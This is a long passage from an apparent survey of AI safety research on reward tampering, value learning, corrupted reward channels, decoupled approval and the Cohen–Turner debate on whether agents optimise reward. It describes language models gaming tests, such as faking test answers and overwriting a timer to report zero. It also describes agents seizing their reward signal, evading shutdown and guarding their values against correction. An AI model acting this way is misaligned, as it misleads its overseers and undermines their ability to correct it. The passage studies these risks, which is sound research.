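Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent's best policy involve one. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving weighted averages, and doesn't change how the agent learns. If there were no penalty for asking the mother, the child would lose nothing by asking her, but the process would be just as riggable.

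### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it treats as an unknown fact, and uses what people tell it as evidence. The drinks assistant would then gain nothing by playing a recording of the owner asking for tea. The recording would sound the same whatever the owner wanted, so a correct update leaves the probability that the owner wants tea at 60 per cent.

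The main example of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, which depends on a fixed parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. For example, if it learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get them coffee but does not want any itself.

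Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips.

- If the person makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.04. The robot infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. The total is 47.84.
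- If the person makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that the person likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The person does better by giving up 0.04 to send a clearer message. A robot that assumed people always act as if alone would expect two paperclips.

According to Claim 4 in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the data people provide is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. The claim assumes that the data are private and uninformative and that the reward does not depend on them, as was assumed earlier for reward functions. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source,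 the agent would not update its beliefs from that source.

Assistance games do not fully meet these assumptions, because a person's actions both provide evidence about their reward and change the world. If someone building a house removes a block from a wall, the assistant learns how high they want the wall to be, and the wall also gets shorter. The assistant may therefore have an incentive to influence the person's actions for reasons other than learning, but only to increase what it believes is the person's reward.

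In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The assistant had to infer which house its partner wanted from more than 10^400 possibilities. It planned ahead using a neural network that predicted rewards and human actions. A simulated partner working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80 per cent, and the partner needed only 158 actions. The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and it learned from their corrections. For example, when it built walls too high and a person broke one of the excess blocks, it removed the rest.

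Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on people's approval. Their experiment did not test this claim. During training, the simulator calculated the reward from the correct house, so the assistant had no human approval to win by deception.

### What people would have said

The other design described by Everitt and colleagues is a *counterfactual* one. The agent maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope:

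- "Maximise the reward written here an hour ago" is uninfluenceable, because the writing is already there.
- "Maximise the reward that will be written here in an hour" is riggable, because the agent can do the writing.
- "Maximise the reward that would have been written here in an hour if we had not turned you on" is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write something in the envelope, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

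The same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For each possible environment, the designers average what the original process would learn from the histories that the safe policy would produce there. The agent's actual behaviour does not affect this average.

Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 5) that a counterfactual agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim depends on the same three assumptions about the reward function as their analysis of self-modification. In the rocks and diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that following that policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, whether or not it visits the user.

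Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design on a grid version of the career example. Money one square north of the agent is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west, the mother is two squares east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of one half. The safe policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs.

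| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
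| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent could predict their answer. But its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it avoids asking them and values the money at half of 10. When the mother would say "banker", the same rule makes it go and ask her, although it already knows her answer. The counterfactual agent makes neither mistake. However, its beliefs about the parents were correct from the start, so the experiment does not show how well an agent could learn what people would have said.

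### Asking people as they are now

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes judging the future by the values people hold before the agent has had a chance to change them. It uses two agents. The first builds a model of the world, including the people in it, but takes no actions. It learns from interactions between people and separate, safe AI systems. It selects the most probable model of a history that has already ended, so nothing it reports can improve its score. The second agent then uses the model to act.

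For each future it considers, the acting agent uses a model of every person to predict how they would rate that future from 0 to 1. In Hibbard's initial version, the rating comes from the person as they would be in that future, so the agent could gain by making people easier to please. In the corrected version, the rating comes from the person as modelled before the agent acts. In Hibbard's notation, u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)) replaces u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), where d is a person, z₀ is the state of the model before the agent acts, z′ is the future, and h_d(z′) is what the person would experience in it. The agent connects two runs of the model so that the present version of the person can explore a simulation of the future before rating it.

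Suppose one plan would cure a disease and another would drug everyone into contentment. People living after the cure would rate that plan 0.9, and people living after the drugging would rate theirs 1. People today would rate the cure 0.8 and the drugging 0.1. The initial version chooses the drug, and the corrected version chooses the cure.

The agent's utility is the average of people's ratings, adjusted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. The list of people is fixed at the start, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. In the 2015 book, Hibbard adds a rule that counts the rating of anyone predicted to die as 0. If three people rate the future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the unadjusted average is 0.7. If the least satisfied person died, leaving out their rating would raise the average to 0.9, but counting it as 0 would lower it to 0.6.

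Fixing the ratings at the start has a drawback, because people's values change. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world by outdated values, just as people today would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The agent must therefore periodically relearn what people value. The agent's design imposes these updates rather than leaving them to its choice, so motivated value selection could lead it to remove them, or to discourage people from changing their minds before the next update.

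Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof that the design avoids all unintended behaviour, and notes that imagining a future is different from living in it. He argues that the design would at least avoid human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to 0. This argument depends on the agent accurately modelling people and predicting the effects of its actions.

### When the agent misinterprets people

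A direct learner needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn this function from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so designers have to supply the function.

Suppose the drinks assistant's designers assume that any voice that sounds like the owner's states the owner's true wish 99 per cent of the time. After the assistant plays its recording, its belief in tea rises from 60 per cent to

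(0.6 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 99.3 per cent.

The intended reward is still a fixed fact, but the agent can again mislead itself about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. Everitt and colleagues reply that such a likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

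Honest behaviour can also be hard to interpret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) observes that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy. The same difficulty arises with the office supplies, where choosing one paperclip and one staple is informative if the person is trying to teach but means nothing if they pick items at random.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey works out what a single programming error could do. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes that action, whatever people tell it. Even if people give the best possible instructions, the average result is

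0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

An off switch does not help if the faulty system can choose whether to obey it, because the system expects to lose reward by shutting down. If the designers hard-code obedience, people can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the loss returns if the system can avoid the place where people can switch it off.

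Earlier theorems showed that a value learner does at least as well as a system that simply obeys, but Carey notes that these theorems assume the learner has correct beliefs about θ given the evidence. More evidence does not correct a wrong formula. One proposed safeguard has the system obey people for a while and check whether its model predicts their instructions. Carey gives a counterexample in which the system cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts perfectly that people will choose "the action", so it passes the check, and then it always does the bad one.

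*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of conditional obedience is desirable or a flaw. An agent that ignores a mistaken instruction can prevent harm, but it can cause harm if the agent itself is mistaken. Greater uncertainty might make an agent more willing to obey, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty also makes the agent perform worse. As a remedy, Carey suggests combining a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately with a value learner that has no reason to disable the module, even if the rest of the learner's design contains errors.

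The counterfactual design avoids having to specify the likelihood by hand. An agent can observe how people update its actual reward function and learn to predict what they would have done under the safe policy. This works only if people respond the same way in both situations. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy is to stand still, nobody would see the agent break a vase, so nobody would tell it to stop breaking vases.

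### Forced answers and later revisions

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that Claims 4 and 5 do not rule out forceful interrogation. Suppose the drinks assistant's owner answers a polite question half the time. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, making tea without an answer is again worth 0.2, so asking politely is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If pestering the owner always produces an answer, it is worth 1 minus the harm it causes. The assistant will therefore pester the owner unless it counts that harm as 0.4 or more. An uninfluenceable learning process does not ensure that it will, so the candidate reward functions have to give enough weight to how the agent treats people.

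Designers may also want to change the learning process after the agent starts work. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent's behaviour can affect which changes they make. To avoid this, designers must settle much of the process in advance. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the real world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and revise.

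Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that both learns its reward through an uninfluenceable process and plans as though that process will never change. The agent can anticipate what it will learn about the intended task, and it has no reason to resist changes to the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the reward function currently in use.

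People could still revise this agent's learning process in response to its behaviour, so the process is still riggable once those revisions are included. The protection comes from leaving them out of the agent's plans. Like the agent that ignores corrections to its reward function, this agent has no reason to preserve people's ability to revise its learning process.

### People whose preferences change

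Direct learning usually assumes that people's preferences are fixed, but an AI system may change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. They then ask which version of the person should judge each step.

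In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these five:

| Objective | Values that judge each step | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Bob has at that step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
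| Final reward | Those Bob has at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | Those Bob has at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts out opposed, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone if he starts out opposed |
| ParetoUD | All the values Bob could come to have | Does nothing |

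Converting Bob gives a total real-time reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps. A shorter planning horizon would prevent this, but not every kind of influence. Clickbait can raise a user's reward immediately and lower it later by eroding trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead has a stronger incentive to use it.

Between updates, Hibbard's design evaluates the future by initial reward. Natural-shifts reward resembles the counterfactual design with doing nothing as the safe policy. Both use a standard the system cannot change, but neither guarantees that the system will leave people's values alone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would become one only if encouraged, and would then come to hate it. His initial values favour encouraging him, and so do the values he would have had without the system.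 The system therefore pushes him into a life he rates at −10 per step. It changes Derek to maximise its objective, without manipulating the objective itself.

ParetoUD avoids this by accepting only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. This rule would also exclude some influence that people might welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a student might resent a demanding course at first and later be glad of it. Legitimate influence therefore cannot be identified from the numbers alone.

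Several of these objectives also require defining "doing nothing", which can be hard. A recommender system, for example, has to put its posts in some order, and any order may affect its users. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system is given every reward function a person might have and how each could arise, so better inference alone would not determine which one it should follow.

They argue that a common way of training language models resembles final reward, because people judge each response after reading it. The model may then learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of any standard that relies only on expressed preferences, since such a standard cannot distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want.

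Some later work allows preferences to change over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person a separate preference parameter in each round and measures how much reward the person and the assistant lose while learning to work together. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations, where social connections and differences between people also affect how well AI keeps up with changing norms.

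*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change over time. If they have thought more carefully, a system could give their later answers more weight. If their answers vary at random, it could use a method that tolerates noise. The system may also need to ignore a change, for instance if someone has stopped considering all the information provided. The right response depends on why the answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

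## Whether reward data can teach an agent to value the world and not the signal

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can't change which utility function is correct, but it still has to infer that function from its evidence. If its only evidence is a record of rewards, a utility function equal to the observed reward will always fit, even though it is the wrong one.

### Why more rewards do not help

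Suppose a chess player considers two utility functions. One gives 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones, and the other copies whatever reward the player receives. While the sensors are intact, both predict the same reward in every game, so even a million games don't change the player's confidence in either one.

Tampered rewards are not evidence against the copying function either. Suppose the player loses a game, but its sensors are rigged to report 1. If the player trusts the sensors, it will rule out the function that values winning. If it allows for the rigging, it will rule out neither function.

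The player's behaviour therefore depends on p, the prior probability it gives the copying function. Honest play, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, has an expected value of 0.4 under either function. Rigging the sensors and losing is worth 1 under the copying function and −1 under the other, so its expected value is 2p − 1. A player that knows what its sensors do will rig them if p is above 0.7, however many games it has played.

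Designers can give the copying function a low prior, exclude it from the candidates, or provide a different kind of evidence. The inner-state condition excludes it, but Everitt and Hutter list how to choose a suitable class of functions as an open question.

### A model of corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, work out how much an agent can learn when some of its rewards are false. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which is what the designers want the agent to earn. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

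observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s).

In most states, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward. The model also covers badly chosen rewards, such as those of a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

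An agent's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment it might face. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x. The second environment has a different corruption function, which makes the observed rewards the same in both. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other.

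Suppose the best policy in one environment would earn 90 over 100 steps and the worst would earn 10. In the mirror image, the two policies swap rewards. An agent that earns 90 in one environment earns 10 in the other, where its regret is 80. The best compromise is to earn 50 in both, with a regret of 40 in each. The robot is in this position if it cannot rule out that the reward for showering is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

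This result is unsurprising, because observed rewards may have no connection to true ones when corruption is unlimited. The 2017 paper therefore adds favourable assumptions. Some states are guaranteed to be uncorrupted, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common.

Even then, two kinds of agent can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises observed reward, and the other maximises expected true reward, using observed reward only as evidence, much like a value learner. With n risky states, either agent's regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten states.

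The agent that uses reward as evidence visits every state and then settles in the one it believes is best. But exactly the same observations could come from another environment, where the chosen state has the lowest true reward and a different state has a true reward of 1. Such an environment needs only two corrupt states. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it makes the same choice in both.

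This holds for almost any prior, but it describes the worst case. An agent whose prior correctly assigned the bad environment a low probability would still do well on average. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is not a fail-safe solution.

### Reports about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is standing there. If the shower falsifies that reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere will contradict it. *Decoupled* feedback lets an agent in one state receive information about the reward in another state. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

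The 2017 paper illustrates the difference with two states, A and B, whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state corrupts the reports it receives there.

| Feedback | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

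With decoupled feedback, the two matching reports could be wrong only if both states they came from were corrupt, and the agent knows that at most one is. If the reports had disagreed, the agent could not have told which was correct. A third source would let it tell, because at least two of the three reports would be correct and would agree.

In general, an agent that can reach every state can learn the whole true reward function if, for each state, it can receive a report from

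- at least one state that is certain to be free of corruption, or
- more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

An agent that maximises expected true reward then has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time.

The theorem requires uncorrupted states to give correct reports about every state they describe. This is plausible for sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is, but it does not hold for a person who is mistaken about showers wherever the robot asks. If every source is wrong in the same way, the agent cannot detect the error.

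Everitt and colleagues apply the conditions to several kinds of evidence. Stories could meet them, because they can describe almost any situation and an agent can hear them in many places. Careful human evaluations could also meet them, because they can reach the agent while it is back in a secure laboratory. Assistance games meet them less easily, because a person's actions mainly provide information about states a few steps away.

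In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an assistant always sees the person choose to stay in one state. Either the person likes it there, or the assistant's perception is faulty in that state. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the only evidence about the person's preference comes from that state. If the assistant thinks faulty perception is less likely, it stays there forever, even if the person would rather be elsewhere. So a direct learner with no motive to falsify its evidence can still settle in a state where the evidence is false. The researchers note that this requires a more elaborate setup than misleading an ordinary reward-seeker.

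Designers who cannot provide such evidence can limit how hard the agent optimises. A *quantiliser* chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards, instead of always taking the highest. Suppose one of 100 states is corrupt, and at least ten have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. A quantiliser that picks one of these at random has at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the corrupt state, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though it never learns which state is corrupt. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

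### Separating the action from the feedback

An agent might influence every channel that carries feedback, so that no feedback is secure from tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) models this case with a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games. This makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy, so the assistant's ratings rise.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a training method for such cases in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the user about the other. The user states how much they approve of the action the agent asked about, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then adjusts the policy only for that action.

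The version based on policy gradients, a common family of training methods, changes the network's parameters by

step size × observed approval × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here k is the action the agent asked about, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses it in state s. The last factor is the direction of change that makes k more likely. High approval for k therefore pushes the policy further towards k.

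Suppose an assistant is equally likely to work or to press a button that adds 10 to any feedback it receives at that step. The user's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button.

| Training | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled: feedback on a separate action | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, only pressing receives the extra 10, so the policy shifts towards pressing. In decoupled training, the assistant presses the button half the time whichever action it is asking about, so both actions gain 5 on average and working keeps its lead of 1.

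Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is then the same as without tampering. The corruption contributes its average size multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). That second average is zero, because making some actions more likely must make others less likely.

The user does not have to recognise tampering, and might give pressing the button an approval of 0 only because it gets no work done. But the proof holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. If pressing the button made the user rate pressing at 10 and working at 0, the average feedback would be 5 for pressing and 0.5 for working, and training would favour pressing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not meet this assumption.

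### Why an advanced agent might test its reward channel

The corruption results show what an agent can fail to learn. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of the signal. Their argument applies to any agent that learns about its goal from its observations, including value learners as well as reward-seekers.

They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models fit all the agent's past rewards:

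- The *distal* model ties reward to the number on the box, and so to the state of the world.
- The *proximal* model ties reward to the number the camera sees.

An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal model would try to control what the camera sees. The agent could test which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model.

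In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.** Cohen's example is a player who faces a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out in each one what earns points.
2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty.** It will therefore pay a small cost for information that could greatly increase its later reward.
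3. **It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.** This can fail in a narrow task. For a chess program, "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth and a computer running the game. But an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras can represent the proximal model at little extra cost.
4. **Testing is cheap.** This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test uses up too much of the time that matters to it.
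5. **Some available course of action would give the agent secure control of its reward.** Cohen thinks this is probably true of an agent with a wide enough range of actions.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.** The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the proximal model is right. Testing that model means giving up one step's reward. If the agent gives the model a probability of 10 per cent, the expected gain from testing is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on each later step, which makes up for the lost reward after 15 steps. An agent that plans five steps ahead would not run the test. Neither would an agent that gave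 the model a probability of one in a billion, unless it expected to act for more than 1.5 billion steps.

The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. The interviewers suggested that the agent might edit its own memory instead, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so the agent would still need to stop them from interfering.

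Using other advanced agents to guard the agent would not help if the same assumptions held for them. The most capable one could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

The third assumption is the identification problem in another form. Designers might try to refute the proximal model by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks the resulting reward as invalid. But the agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees when nobody has pressed the button". Each correction reaches the agent through another signal, which a new proximal model can include. Cohen suggests that enough of these complications might make the proximal models too complex for the agent to give much weight to, and would like researchers to investigate this.

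An agent can also behave well without finding out which model is right. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result any of its plausible models predicts. Suppose one model ties reward to a number typed on a keyboard, and another ties it to the operators' satisfaction. Taking over the keyboard might be worth 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. The pessimistic agent values the takeover at 0 and keeps working. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try the takeover to learn which model was correct. Pessimism prevents the takeover only if the agent gives the satisfaction model enough weight to count it as plausible.

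### Turner's objection

Cohen's agent tries to maximise reward and investigates where it comes from. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that training would normally produce an agent like this. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward. Turner accepts that such agents are possible and that AIXI is one.

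The objection starts from what reward does during training. In the policy-gradient formula, approval or reward multiplies a change to the network, making the computations that led to an action more or less likely to run again. The formula doesn't require the trained network to represent reward, let alone value it.

Turner imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is mostly processing the rubbish and the bin at that point, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes and that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to press buttons and put away less rubbish, which is a bad result by its current goals, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons, even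 when they know the drugs would be rewarding.

This is Omohundro's goal-preservation argument, applied to whatever goals training happens to produce.

Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that primarily pursue it. Training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

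Mathematical proofs that learning algorithms find the reward-maximising policy do not settle the matter either, because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover the effects of every action. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried everything, so it might never try the action that seizes control of its reward.

Turner acknowledges limits to the argument. If the robot pressed the button by chance early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. A note added in 2023 also restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

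In the interview, Cohen responded to Turner's view by arguing that an agent facing new tasks has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should achieve, whether or not anyone calls them reward. If the agent can control those observations, the argument about testing them applies. Cohen also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Where Turner's supporters might say that a program simply wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen's description makes clear that the program must have a very strong bias towards the distal model. Turner's account of training is a reason to expect such a bias in some agents, but Cohen's video-game example is a reason to doubt that it would survive in an agent that must keep working out new goals.

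### The dispute over language models

The dispute revived when language models began to cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected test answers without calculating them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that such behaviour used to happen mainly by accident during exploration. Recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them, then deliberately take unwanted actions to score well.

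Turner replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours: specification gaming, such as faking test answers, and reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the numerical signal for its own sake. Turner considers nearly all observed cases to be specification gaming, and points out that in an Anthropic experiment Claude very rarely rewrote its reward function when it had the chance.

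*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that designers can address current reward hacking by specifying rewards better, but that wireheading calls for systems that cannot control their reward signals.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it values reward for its own sake. A model that writes that it should do something to get higher reward may value reward itself, or may want it as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI.

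Commenters on the essay questioned how sharp the distinction is. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with test code. This commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward, but thought a stronger form of the same tendency could be dangerous for similar reasons. Another cited a model that was asked to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to report zero. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. If so, the model committed input tampering, whether it wanted reward or only wanted to appear to have finished the task.

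Turner also withdrew one of the 2022 arguments, that a network would learn other goals before it had any concept of reward, so reward-seeking would develop too late to become its main goal. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. That text also includes descriptions of clever AIs seeking reward, which the models may come to imitate. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one unprompted.

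The prediction would fail if a model trained in the standard way chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This result would count only if the model had not been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

### What survives if Turner is right

Training an agent with reward does not necessarily give it the goal of maximising reward. Dewey claimed that reinforcement learning in general does so, and Ring and Orseau gave their reward-seeker this goal by definition. Their conclusions still hold for any agent that does plan to maximise its predicted reward. Turner suggests that the important factor may be how much of an agent's computation consists of searching through possible outcomes when it acts. A system that searches for plans with the highest predicted reward is closer to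 AIXI than the rubbish-collecting robot is.

The identification problem remains in a broader form. Rewards for putting rubbish in a bin are consistent with wanting clean floors, full bins, a person's approval or presses of the button. A Bayesian value learner's prior determines how it chooses among goals that fit the evidence equally well. In a trained network, the outcome depends on the initial weights, the training method and the order of experiences. Turner's argument gives reason to think the copying function is a less likely result, but no reason to think the intended goal is more likely than the remaining wrong ones.

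Goal preservation also remains a motive for tampering, since Turner's case against wireheading relies on it. A robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to stop people from training it to care about something else. Turner's essay includes a remark by the researcher Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. Such an agent would tamper with its reward process without seeking reward.

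Decoupled approval does not depend on whether reward data can teach an agent to value the world, because its proof concerns which actions training reinforces and assumes nothing about what the agent wants. The value-learning designs depend on this more. Their formulas specify what an agent should maximise, but a network trained to score well on such a formula might learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training. The theorems about value learners apply directly only to a system that calculates its beliefs about utility functions and uses them to plan.

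## Tests of tampering in trained agents and language models

Most experiments on tampering use agents that learn by trial and error, rather than the planners described in theorems about value learners. Researchers have given these agents access to different parts of the reward process. A model that gets a high score for a poor answer has gamed its grader, but it has tampered only if it changes the grader, the score the grader issues or the information the grader receives.

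### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. Kumar and colleagues removed this protection in REALab, a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can pick up either block.

To record a reward of 1, the program places the "offset" block 1 unit to the right of where the "base" block started. The agent then reads the distance between the two blocks. If it has carried the base block 5 units to the left, it reads 6 instead of 1. Every later reading will also be 5 too high, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Moving the offset block falsifies only one reading, since the program repositions that block at every step.

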